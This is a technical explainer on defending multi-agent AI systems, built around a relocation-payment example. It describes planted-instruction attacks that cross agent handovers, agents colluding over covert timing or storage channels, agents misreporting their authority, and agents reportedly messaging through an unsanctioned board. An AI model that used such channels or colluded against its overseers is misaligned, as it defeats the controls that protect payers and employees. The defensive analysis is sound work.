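A unique request identifier prevents a duplicate payment after a restart, if the bank supports it. The supervisor creates the identifier when it stages the payment and saves it before sending the request. After the restart, it sends the same request with the same identifier. The bank recognises the identifier and returns the original result instead of making another payment. The identifier must stay the same on every attempt, because the bank would treat a request with a new one as a new payment.

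When Cordon lacks this assurance, it resends an action that it may already have sent only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the action for investigation or compensation. If the employer's bank does not recognise repeated identifiers, someone has to check the account before anyone tries again.

Ben's and Carla's payments are simpler to handle because they never left the outbox. Before releasing them, the supervisor should check that the approvals are still valid. If a manager cancelled Ben's claim during the interruption, the supervisor can remove his payment without contacting the bank.

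This design cannot undo Anna's payment once it has settled. If the manager learns that she never moved, the employer can ask for the money back, but she may refuse or may have spent it. The text in the payment's reference field has also reached her bank. With staging, the employer could stop the payment only before the supervisor sent it.

The agents' memory needs correcting too. If the payments agent stored a note that all three employees had been paid, it might use it in a later session, so the supervisor's record should overrule the note. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. They argue that every outside commitment should remain traceable to the stored record that authorised it.

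### What the tests of Cordon found

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which covered coding, office work, customer support and other jobs. Without protection, the agent committed a harmful effect in all 45, while Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Adapters that imitated existing kinds of defence stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage, and missed 26.

The comparison is less decisive than these numbers suggest. Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapters. They paired each of nine kinds of defence with each of five kinds of risk, so they tested each adapter on only five workflows and never tested a workflow against several defences at once. The figure of 14 is therefore a total across different defences, not the result for any single product. A company that already combines a sandbox, output filters and approval might stop more.

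The workflows also test the failures that Cordon was designed to prevent. They show that staging can catch harm spread over several steps, but not how Cordon would perform against an attacker who knew its rules and looked for effects it could not observe. Cordon's guarantees exclude such effects, including those of unsupported plug-ins and remote services that change their behaviour.

The rollback tests used five scripted failures, each repeated three times. In each run, an agent made a bad change, the system undid it, and a check tested whether work could continue. The table compares Cordon with common commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files.

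| Method | Median time to undo | Median time for the whole test | Median number of differences left | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left untracked files behind. Adding a clean-up command removed them, but Git still did not restore some file permissions. Cordon recovered completely every time. The whole test took longer with Cordon because it prepares for a rollback before anything goes wrong. The test covered only files, so it did not measure recovery from a crash like the one in the payment example.

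Cordon's effect on running time depended on whether requests were approved. Without Cordon, a task took 25.55 seconds on average. With it, the average rose by 22.7% to 31.35 seconds when every request was approved, and fell by 7.5% to 23.64 seconds when every risky request was refused. Chen and colleagues attribute the time saved to harmful runs that ended early, but such runs are rare in ordinary work. A better guide to how much Cordon slows everyday work is its own processing, which took between 22.2% and 23.4% of the running time, excluding the wait for approval.

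On subsets of two public benchmarks without attacks, Cordon did not noticeably reduce the number of correct results. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the score was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the score was 100% in both cases. These scores don't measure how often a user had to approve something.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

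Staging gives someone a chance to refuse an action, but it offers little protection if the agent can approve its own request. Separation of duties means that no single party can both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Companies have long applied this rule to payments. For the relocation claims, it must apply to people as well as agents, because a dishonest manager who could both open a claim and approve the transfer could commit fraud alone.

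Approval for a payment has to come from ordinary code, or from a person whom the agents cannot impersonate. Using two agents does not automatically separate the duties, because the records agent could approve a payment at the payments agent's request, and both could rely on the same false document.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system with four roles:

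- A planner drafts the action.
- A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- An executor carries out only approved actions.
- An auditor reviews the records afterwards.

The gate and the executor use fixed rules, so a persuasive argument has no effect on them. An agent can submit an action as a form with separate fields for the operation, the file and other details, which lets the gate check each field without interpreting a free-text command. If the gate refers an action to a person and nobody answers in time, it blocks the action.

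An approval also has to cover the exact action. Jing's first version checked only a description of the operation, so an agent could get approval for a file and then replace its contents. In tests, two of seven such attempts deleted a harmless decoy. Jing fixed this with a digest, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. The executor recalculates the digest just before acting and stops if it has changed. None of the seven attempts worked after the fix.

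In the wider benchmark, checking the digest in the executor raised the share of changes blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing also found that an earlier version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Limiting each approval to a single use raised this to 100%.

Metere explains that approving an operation and its target is not enough, because the result can still differ from what was approved. For example, a person might approve adding one line to a file, and the agent might add a different line to the same file. For a payment, the approval should include the payer's account, the payee's account, the sum, the currency, the reference text and the request identifier.

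The information shown to the manager must come from that same data. If the payments agent writes its own summary for the manager, the digest could protect a payment from changes even though the manager never meant to approve it. The supervisor should therefore display the actual account and amount, and label any explanation as the agent's own.

Approvals should also expire, because a relocation claim may change while its payment waits. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about relying on old permission checks. Cordon limits each approval to one object, action, destination and time period. The employer could let an approval last for an hour and cancel it immediately if anyone edits the claim.

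Spending limits address a different danger, that each payment may be correct while the total is too high. Metere's list of permissions includes a payment permission with a stated amount, but the supervisor must also add payments together, or an agent could split a large payment into smaller ones. Suppose a claim has a ceiling of $5,000 and the agent prepares payments of $3,000 and $2,500, which are each below the ceiling but total $5,500. If the supervisor reserves $3,000 when the agent stages the first payment, only $2,000 remains, and it will refuse the second.

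### What the separated roles achieved and cost

Jing tested the system on 313 cases, including normal work, openly dangerous commands, disguised commands, changes after approval and broken components. The table shows the results for 117 disguised commands that could have run and 54 harmless tasks.

| Protection | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
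| Simple text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| Separated roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Separated roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Much of the protection came from the sandbox. With separated roles alone, 30.8% of attacks succeeded, because fixed rules could not cover every way to express a forbidden operation. Adding the sandbox reduced this to 7.7%, because it limited what a command could reach, however the command was written.

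The sandbox also caused all the false refusals. The policy allowed writing to a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed it only in the working folder, so the executor refused some tasks that the gate had approved. Better configuration might prevent these refusals. The 11.1% figure is also uncertain because it represents six of 54 tasks (95% confidence interval: 5.2% to 22.2%).

Jing calculated the 7.7% figure partly with a model of the sandbox. A separate test ran 94 commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that could properly test it, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are nearly equal, but the model had predicted none of these five. One exposed a real flaw in the sandbox, which blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the disk that held the workspace.

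Jing also tested 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off. Turning it off let through 45 commands that it had blocked, and no command that it had allowed became blocked. This supports the conclusion that the sandbox matters, even though the model was wrong about individual cases.

When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it refused to act in 87.5% of cases. For payments, an employer would want this rate much closer to 100%, since a missing policy file should never allow a transfer. The tests also found four programming defects that design reviews had missed. One of them made the system look safer because it caused the system to refuse actions it should have evaluated.

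Jing compared this design with three recent models that were only instructed to seek approval before dangerous actions. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These rates may make the models look worse than they are in practice, because Jing counted even a correct request for a person's approval as permission, assuming that the agent might approve its own request.

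The same assumption applies to the system with separated roles, so its results exclude any benefit from a careful human reviewer. The models and the system also faced different sets of cases. One researcher ran the study on a single Windows computer and excluded collusion between agents. The study gives good reasons to bind each approval to an exact action and use that approval only once, but its percentages may not apply to a company's payment system.

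### What does a human reviewer add?

Human approval is most useful when it depends on information that the environment lacks. Code can compare an account number with the payroll register more reliably than a manager can, but only the manager can phone Carla or notice that an employee who claims moving costs still works at the old office.

Human approval is less useful when people face a constant stream of requests. Metere argues that overloaded reviewers approve everything, so the safeguard exists only in name. Metere does not measure this effect and works for a company that develops an agent runtime. The high approval rate in Claude Code fits the argument but does not prove it. Jing does not measure human approval either, and warns that an agent may persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

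Even a conscientious reviewer has little time for each request when there are many. A manager who spends 40 minutes a day on 200 requests has 12 seconds for each. If ordinary code settles 180 of them, the manager has two minutes for each of the remaining 20. Experiments would be needed to show whether the extra time improves decisions.

Metere reduces the number of approval requests by having skills checked in advance. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, with a manifest that lists what it may do. For an unverified skill, the runtime requests approval for every irreversible call. Once an authorised reviewer has examined the skill, the runtime automatically approves the calls listed in the manifest and requests approval only for others. The agent cannot edit the skill during the session, because an edit would invalidate the earlier review.

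This saves effort, but it relies more on the original review and less on checking individual calls. A skill that correctly pays relocation claims could still pay the wrong person if it received false bank details. For the relocation claims, the employer could let code approve drafts and other reversible changes, while managers continue to approve transfers. The employer should also phone the employee to confirm new bank details, because a manager who sees only the screen has no better evidence than the agent had.

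## What changes when many agents share an environment?

When several agents work together, the group can break a rule even if every action passes its own check, such as a manager's approval of a payment. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent supplies the digits 12, another supplies 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A filter that looks for the whole code in each message finds nothing, but the third agent can now send the code to someone who isn't authorized to have it.

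### How safe permissions add up to an unsafe group

Zhang and colleagues split protected records across several messages or agents, then put the same proposed actions through two reviews, one that examined each piece separately and one that examined all the pieces together. Of 480 actions that the policy forbade, the separate review allowed 413 and the combined review allowed none. With either review, the agents completed 459 of 480 permitted uses.

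The researchers chose pieces that would each pass the separate check, so the 413 figure doesn't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary work. In another test, models wrote their own messages from pieces the researchers assigned. The final agent rebuilt a forbidden record in 3 of 60 cases, and combined review blocked all three. This result is only partly reassuring, because the agents also completed just 15 of the 60 permitted uses.

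Combined review must also connect pieces of the same record. When the researchers spread a record over as many agents as possible, the review had all the pieces but failed to connect them in 19 of 168 cases. Those actions went ahead because the system blocked only what it recognised. An employer could instead block every unrecognised action, but that would also block some legitimate ones.

Permissions combine in much the same way as data. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives an exact criterion. Let Aᵢ be the set of things agent i can do, and let 𝓑 be a list of the smallest combinations of abilities that can produce a forbidden result. If each agent is safe alone, the group is unsafe exactly when

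B ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ for some B in 𝓑

For the relocation claims, one dangerous combination is reading a personnel file and sending text to an outside website. The records agent can read the file and the research agent can send the text, so the group fails the test although each agent passes it. Software can run this test quickly once somebody has listed the dangerous combinations. But the test assumes that the agents pool all their abilities, so the group would fail even if the supervisor blocked every message between them.

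Testing each agent alone does not show that the group is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input when they work alone but unsafe when they work together. For one class of systems, it proves that a dangerous call either happens within a certain number of steps or never happens. A long enough test would therefore show whether a dangerous call will happen, but the number of steps required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

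### Which agents can reach which?

To judge an arrangement, the employer can draw it as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each channel. The relocation group's graph has three arrows. The records agent sends the city to the research agent, and sends the employee number and the ceiling to the payments agent. The research agent sends a price to the payments agent.

Two paths through this graph are dangerous. Personnel data can pass from the records agent to the research agent and out to the web in a search. In the other direction, text from a web page can pass from the research agent to the payments agent and cause a payment.

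An agent can reach the agents it can message, the agents those can message, and so on until there are no more to add. The table shows the result for four arrangements.

| Channels | Records can reach | Research can reach | Payments can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six possible channels | Research, payments | Records, payments | Records, research |
| The employer's three channels | Research, payments | Payments | Nobody |
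| The same three, without records → research | Payments | Payments | Nobody |
| As in the row above, plus payments → research | Payments, research | Payments | Research |

In the third row, the supervisor takes the city from the claim form, so the records agent no longer needs to contact the research agent. This closes the path from the personnel files to the web. In the fourth row, a developer has let the payments agent ask the research agent for a second price. The records agent can reach the research agent again, through the payments agent, although nobody changed the records agent's permissions. The employer therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever somebody adds a channel.

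The employer can't remove the channel from the research agent to the payments agent, because the payment depends on the price the research agent sends. The supervisor can instead filter the channel to accept only a single number within a set range. The research agent can then no longer send free text to any other agent, though it can still send a false price.

If every agent may message every other agent, n agents have n(n − 1) directed channels. A group of 3 agents has 6, and a group of 100 has 9,900. Nobody can review that many by hand, so a large group needs a supervisor that blocks every channel an administrator hasn't approved.

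*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses reachability as a cautious screening test. Its graph has arrows for direct messages and for shared resources that one agent writes to and another reads. A path between two agents means that one could influence the other, but not that any data travelled the whole path, because the message on one arrow may be unrelated to the message on the next. If there is no path, the employer can rule out influence, provided the graph includes every channel.

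### Delegation in which authority can only shrink

Some channels between agents carry authority as well as data. When one agent delegates a task to another, it also passes on some of the authority to do it. If the second agent has broader permissions than the first, it can become a confused deputy, meaning it can be led to misuse those permissions on the first agent's behalf.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) prevents this by giving a chain of agents only the authority that all of them share. If T(v) is the set of tools agent v may use, the authority of a chain π that runs from v₀ to vₖ is

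T(π) = T(v₀) ∩ T(v₁) ∩ … ∩ T(vₖ)

Another agent in the chain can remove tools from this set but cannot add any. The chain has a maximum length and takes on the strictest security settings of any agent in it. If any agent would need approval for an action, the whole chain needs it.

This rule can be too strict for specialists. The records agent isn't allowed to use the web, so if it asked the research agent for a price, the chain's shared authority would include no web access and the request would fail. The employer can avoid this by having the supervisor give each agent its part of the claim directly, so that no agent needs to rely on another's authority.

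A credential can carry these limits. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that an agent can restrict further before passing them on. Cryptography prevents the agent from removing a restriction. This protects every later step but not the initial choice of permissions, which some systems leave to a language model.

Giving each agent narrow credentials doesn't limit what the group does in total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. The remedy is to reserve each action against a shared limit, as with payments under one claim's ceiling. Checking the limit and reserving the action must be one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last item.

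The group also needs shared limits on searches, messages and new agents. If each agent had only its own limit, an agent that can start others could raise the group's total by starting more.

When a manager cancels a claim, the supervisor has to withdraw the authority of every agent further down the chain, because a delegated agent may keep working after the original task has changed. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that follows these chains of delegation. An agent with authority from two independent sources keeps its access while at least one of them remains valid.

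The agents must also be able to tell who sent a message. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of groups of agents, describes attacks that intercept and rewrite messages without compromising the model at either end. Digital signatures prevent this, as does a supervisor that identifies each sender by its connection. But an authentic message from the research agent may still repeat a stranger's words, so the message must also carry a record of where its data came from.

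### Separating instructions from data between agents

When an agent writes a summary, it may lose the record of where each piece of information came from. Suppose the research agent reports that a moving company quoted $2,400 and that finance has approved the price. The payments agent can't tell whether the claim of approval came from finance or from the moving company's web page. Anthropic uses the term "trust escalation" for the danger of trusting such a summary more than its source.

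Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence. For example, a web page could supply a price but not an approval. Limiting the form of the answer isn't enough, because a "yes" from a source with no right to approve a release could still cause confidential data to be released.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents is safe when each one uses CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. They built a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, then asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, because their planning models never read the data.

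The protection failed at the next handover. The coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as if its user had written it. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

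They also prove that if agents can pass the result of one tool to another tool or agent, any group of two or more agents that has a source of untrusted data can fail in this way, even if each agent is secure alone.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts:

- **The message** contains the instructions. The receiving agent's planning model reads it.
- **The variables** contain data under named headings. The planning model never reads their contents, and its program retrieves them only when it runs.

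The software that runs these programs blocks any message that depends on a tool's output and keeps the labels attached to the variables. In the relocation example, a coordinator would instruct the payments agent to prepare a payment for the claim and put the price in a variable, so an instruction hidden in the price could not change the payments agent's plan.

The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo, which divides the tools among a coordinator's specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

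| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, leaving 0.2% successful. Reducing that to zero stopped about nine more attacks out of 4,745, but all of them involved boundary laundering. The attack goals come from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who targeted the handovers between agents might succeed more often against separately protected agents.

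Multi-CaMeL works only when the agents form a tree, in which each agent has one parent and communicates only with its parent and children. The relocation agents would need a coordinator to fit this pattern, because the payments agent currently receives data from both of the others. Groups that share memory or exchange messages as equals remain an open problem.

Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing steps run, and the current software misses some indirect dependencies. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL without any rules on the data, so the results don't show whether it would stop a payment to a false account number.

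### Shared files and services

Agents can influence each other without exchanging a message. A shared folder or memory is an intended channel if the developers provided it for cooperation. A service becomes an unintended channel if one agent can change something in it that another can see, such as a file name or a comment on a ticket. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

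All of these belong in the graph. If the three relocation agents can read and write the same folder, they have all six channels, regardless of the rules on messages. The employer could give each agent its own folder and let the supervisor copy approved items between them.

When agents have to share files, labels can follow the data from one agent to the next. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a file takes on the restrictions of the agent that writes it, and any agent that reads the file takes them on too. If the records agent reads a salary and writes a note, an agent that opens the note can no longer send data over the network or start another program. Only an authorised release, such as removing the private details, lifts these restrictions. The paper's proof covers only the channels that the supervisor controls.

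### Shared memory and unconfirmed records

Labels limit where shared data can go but don't ensure that it is correct or current. Suppose HR lowers the ceiling for a claim from $5,000 to $4,000 while a records agent is still using the old figure. If the agent then saves $5,000 to shared memory, it overwrites the correction, and the payments agent may act on the wrong number.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat saving a record and accepting it as a basis for action as separate steps. Their system handles the ceiling as follows:

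1. The records agent starts a transaction and receives a snapshot of the shared memory.
2. It saves the ceiling as a tentative record, with its source, its permissions and the records it came from. Other agents normally can't see it yet.
3. MemTX checks that the evidence is strong enough, that the record is still valid, that it doesn't conflict with another record and that it doesn't depend on anything withdrawn.
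4. If the record passes, MemTX commits it and other agents can use it.
5. Before any irreversible action, such as a payment, MemTX checks for tentative records that are still waiting. It blocks the action if there are any outside the agent's snapshot.

The conflict check first tests whether the agent's write is out of date. If somebody committed a new value after the agent took its snapshot, the write fails, however authoritative its source. Otherwise, the check keeps the value from the more authoritative source. If two sources have equal authority, the new record waits for a person to decide. The records agent's write of $5,000 would fail because HR committed its correction after the snapshot.

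When a committed record turns out to be wrong, MemTX withdraws the conclusions agents drew from it and sets aside summaries for rebuilding. It marks reversible actions for compensation and lists the irreversible ones. This repair covers only the connections MemTX recorded.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models on 90 cases: 60 that contained a trap and 30 ordinary tasks. MemTX handled 75.6% to 95.6% of the cases correctly, depending on the model, and ranked first among nine methods with four of the models. With the fifth, GPT-5.5, a version of Cordon with an added repair feature scored 77.8% and MemTX scored 75.6%, a statistical tie.

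The methods differed more in the harm they allowed. In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that allowed no harmful refunds with any model, while the improved version of Cordon allowed harm in a quarter of the episodes with GPT-5.5. On 56 harder cases, MemTX scored between 87.5% and 92.9% with four models but only 51.8% with Qwen2.5-14B.

These results are somewhat biased towards MemTX, because the researchers designed the cases around the failures it addresses and rebuilt the competing systems themselves. After fixing a defect that an earlier check had exposed, they checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the protocol and found no violations.

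Two kinds of failure remained. In one group of hard cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. Every method failed all of these cases with every model. In another group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent tried again with a new snapshot. That snapshot already included the newer value, so the old value no longer counted as late and could take precedence if its source had more authority.

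MemTX also has a stricter gate for actions outside the system, which requires the snapshot to contain at least one fully confirmed record. That record may be unrelated to the action, so a payment could pass because the memory contains a confirmed city, even if nobody has confirmed the ceiling.

The undeclared copies suggest that the runtime should record where data came from instead of relying on agents to report it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in 676 of 840 test cases, where at least one agent misreported what a message permitted or how much authority it had, despite explicit instructions about recording sources. When the runtime recorded the connections and a fixed program checked the final action, no forbidden action went ahead in any of the 480 cases run with each of four models.

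### Collusion, spreading instructions and accidental harm

When agents cause harm together, they may be deliberately working against their overseers, but they may also be repeating an instruction that an attacker planted or relying on each other's outdated records. The evidence and remedies differ for each cause.

The evidence on deliberate collusion mainly shows that it is possible. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which agents coordinated through hidden channels in apparently normal messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer who reads every message may still be unable to distinguish such coordination from ordinary conversation. The paper's stated aim is to anticipate threats that are not yet widely observed, so it gives little basis for estimating how often deployed agents collude.

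Two agents can agree without colluding, for example because they use the same model or read the same false document. When one agent must approve another's request, the employer should check the graph for a path from the requesting agent to the approving agent.

There is stronger evidence that manipulated instructions can spread. Yang and colleagues describe several demonstrations in which malicious content passed between agents through messages, retrieved documents and stored memory. In one, called CORBA, the content made agents stop working, and this behaviour spread through the group. The connections between agents affect how far an instruction travels, and shared memory can preserve it after the original source is gone. There is much less research on recovery than on spread.

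The MemTX tests give direct evidence that shared state alone can cause harm, because some cases involve no attacker, only outdated or conflicting records. But the researchers wrote the cases, so the tests don't show how often these problems occur in practice. Transactions are the natural remedy, but they would do little against colluding agents, which could follow every rule of the shared memory and still pass hidden signals.

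An agent that causes harm in a group might have made the same mistake alone. To check, Yang and colleagues recommend running the same task with the connection between agents removed and comparing the results. This comparison doesn't work for collusion, which can't happen without a relationship between agents. Few studies isolate the effect of interaction well, so it is hard to say how much risk comes from the number of agents and how much from the agents themselves.

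### Narrowing covert channels

Colluding agents with no approved way to communicate may still use covert channels of the kind Lampson described. The table groups these channels by what carries the information.

| Type | What carries the information | How to narrow it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden content | The wording or layout of a permitted message | Allow only fixed fields with short lists of values | Agents can't explain unusual cases |
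| Storage | Something one agent changes and another observes, such as a file's size | Give each agent separate storage | More copies and less reuse |
| Timing | The moment a message arrives, or the load on a shared machine | Release messages at fixed times and reserve computing capacity | Delays and idle machines |
| Choices and errors | Which action an agent takes, or whether a request fails | Follow the same steps for every case and return uniform errors | Unnecessary steps and harder fault-finding |

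The employer can estimate how much information a channel might carry. If a message can arrive at any of k distinguishable times, its timing carries at most log₂ k bits. An agent that can choose any second within an hour has 3,600 options, or about 11.8 bits. If the supervisor releases messages only every ten minutes, the agent has six options and the limit falls to about 2.6 bits. With a single release each hour, the timing carries no information. Whether a message arrives at all can still carry one bit, unless the supervisor sends one for every claim.

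These limits take time and effort, so the employer should apply them first to channels that lead to the outside world. In the relocation group, that means anything the records agent can use to influence the research agent. Hardware can help enforce which channels exist, as in the MICA system, but a permitted message can still contain hidden data.

Error messages need attention because an agent can learn from a refusal. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the original CaMeL retries a task after a failure, and that repeated failures can reveal protected information. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, which closes this channel but leaves more tasks unfinished.

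There is little evidence about other covert channels between agents. Yang and colleagues found few controlled studies of timing or network channels, so nobody knows how much data current agents could pass through them in practice. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the traditional approach of listing channels and reducing their capacity may not be enough as agents become more strategic.

### What separation costs

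Dividing work among agents does not necessarily reduce how many tasks they complete. When Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents, the agents completed an average of 71.7% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 71.0% for a single agent. Completion rates fell when the researchers restricted how the agents handled data.

Using CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data apart between agents, removed another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the overall loss therefore came from the protection inside each agent.

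Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before it could read any results. If a result showed that the task needed an extra step, the agent couldn't add one. In some cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for other dates, and the coordinator continued without noticing. Restrictions that protect an agent from hostile text can also prevent it from seeing legitimate warnings.

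A security test that counts only blocked actions will miss these costs. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair each forbidden use of data with a permitted use that the task requires. They score each pair as

C = (1 − D) × A

D is 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead, and A is 1 if the permitted use succeeds. A system that refuses everything scores zero. A filter that recognised only the type of data usually withheld the forbidden item, but it never handled both uses in a pair correctly, because two items of the same type can have opposite permissions. Identifying the exact item as well, and enforcing the decision with fixed code, raised the score to about 99%.

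Good controls can recover some of the lost work. In one test, a model had to combine pieces of a record for a permitted use and succeeded in 14 of 40 cases, while fixed code succeeded in all 40 with the same pieces. In 24 tests with the Sonnet 4.5 model, adding runtime controls reduced targeted harmful actions from 21 to zero and raised completed tasks from 9 to 21. But the benchmark marks a task as failed if the agent makes forbidden changes alongside the right ones, so much of the gain in completed tasks came from preventing side effects. The same controls reduced task completion with a Qwen model.

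Separation should hinder work on the relocation claims very little, because every claim needs the same few values. It would hinder agents working together on an open-ended investigation more, because nobody can predict which findings they will need to share.

The employer can also keep most channels open in normal use and cut them when something goes wrong. *Airlock: Bounding the Multi-Agent Blast Radius via Selective Online Containment* (2026) describes a runtime that does this (a different system from the Airlock of Abdollahi and colleagues). The runtime records which agents have influenced which others. After an alert, it blocks a wide set of channels, then narrows the block to the smallest set needed to contain the problem.

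In tests where the problem had spread densely, this preserved 46 percentage points more healthy work than quarantining the whole group. It also blocked every faulty action after the alert. But the cut depends on an accurate record of influence, so an undeclared copy like those in the MemTX tests could leave an affected agent connected.

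## Can hardware protect the agents from the operator of the machine?

If the employer rents its machine from a cloud company, an administrator there could get around the controls described so far, for example by reading a salary from memory or changing the supervisor's list of payees. A trusted execution environment protects the agent and its data from the host, whereas an ordinary sandbox only protects the host.

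A processor with a trusted execution environment protects the agents by encrypting their memory and blocking attempts by the host's operating system or hypervisor to read or change it. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the cloud provider runs the processor, its maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer therefore has to trust the maker instead of the cloud provider. The customer also needs a sandbox, because a trusted execution environment does not limit what the agent inside it may do.

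### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Trusted execution environments differ in how much they enclose. A process enclave, such as Intel's SGX, protects selected parts of one program and leaves the operating system outside, so the employer has to trust little software beyond the enclave's own code. This suits a small component, such as the one that holds the bank credential. But an enclave has limited protected memory, and every entry and exit takes time, so Forough and colleagues consider it cumbersome for a whole agent with its tools.

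A confidential virtual machine puts an entire virtual machine, with its own operating system, inside the protected area. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA work this way. A company can move an existing agent into one with few changes. The company then has to trust everything in the guest system, and by default the hardware does little to separate the programs there from each other.

Neither type protects a model that runs on a separate graphics processor (GPU), as most large models do. The GPU has its own memory, where the host could read the prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). A vulnerability called LeftoverLocals also let one customer's program reconstruct another customer's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that protects the GPU's memory and encrypts data sent to it.

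| Type | What it protects from the host | What the employer must trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Selected parts of one program | The processor and the enclave's code | Little protected memory; slow entries and exits |
| Confidential virtual machine | A whole guest system in main memory | The processor, its firmware and all the software in the guest | GPU memory stays outside |
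| Confidential GPU | Weights, prompts and working data while the model runs | The GPU, its firmware and the confidential virtual machine that controls it | It cannot form a complete boundary alone |

The GPU's protection has caused only a small slowdown in tests. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks on the H100 in which it reduced throughput by 4–8%, with smaller losses when the GPU handled more requests at once. Few tests have covered the largest models or many agents sharing one GPU.

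Some systems protect only the most sensitive parts of a model and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. In 2026, researchers took about six minutes to recover the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model protected this way. They exploited a common shortcut in these systems that reuses secret values.

### How remote attestation works

The employer cannot inspect a rented machine, and a dishonest operator could simply claim that it runs the right software. Remote attestation replaces the operator's word with signed evidence from the hardware. Suppose the employer has encrypted a personnel file and wants to give the decryption key to a records agent in the cloud:

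1. **Challenge.** The employer sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** The hardware or its firmware has already calculated a digest of the software it loaded.
3. **Signature.** The processor puts the digest, the random number and its firmware version in a report, then signs the report with a key that only a genuine processor should have.
4. **Verification.** The employer checks the signature against the maker's certificates and confirms that the random number is its own. It also checks that the firmware is current and that the digest matches the software it approved.
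5. **Release.** If every check passes, the employer sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. The report must also identify the encrypted connection, or the operator could pass on a genuine report from one machine and receive the key on another. Systems usually do this by including a digest of the connection's public key in the report.

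An attestation report shows which software is running but not which machine is at the other end of the connection, so the employer needs separate evidence of the machine's identity. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The problem affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process private WhatsApp data.

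### How Omega puts many agents in one confidential machine

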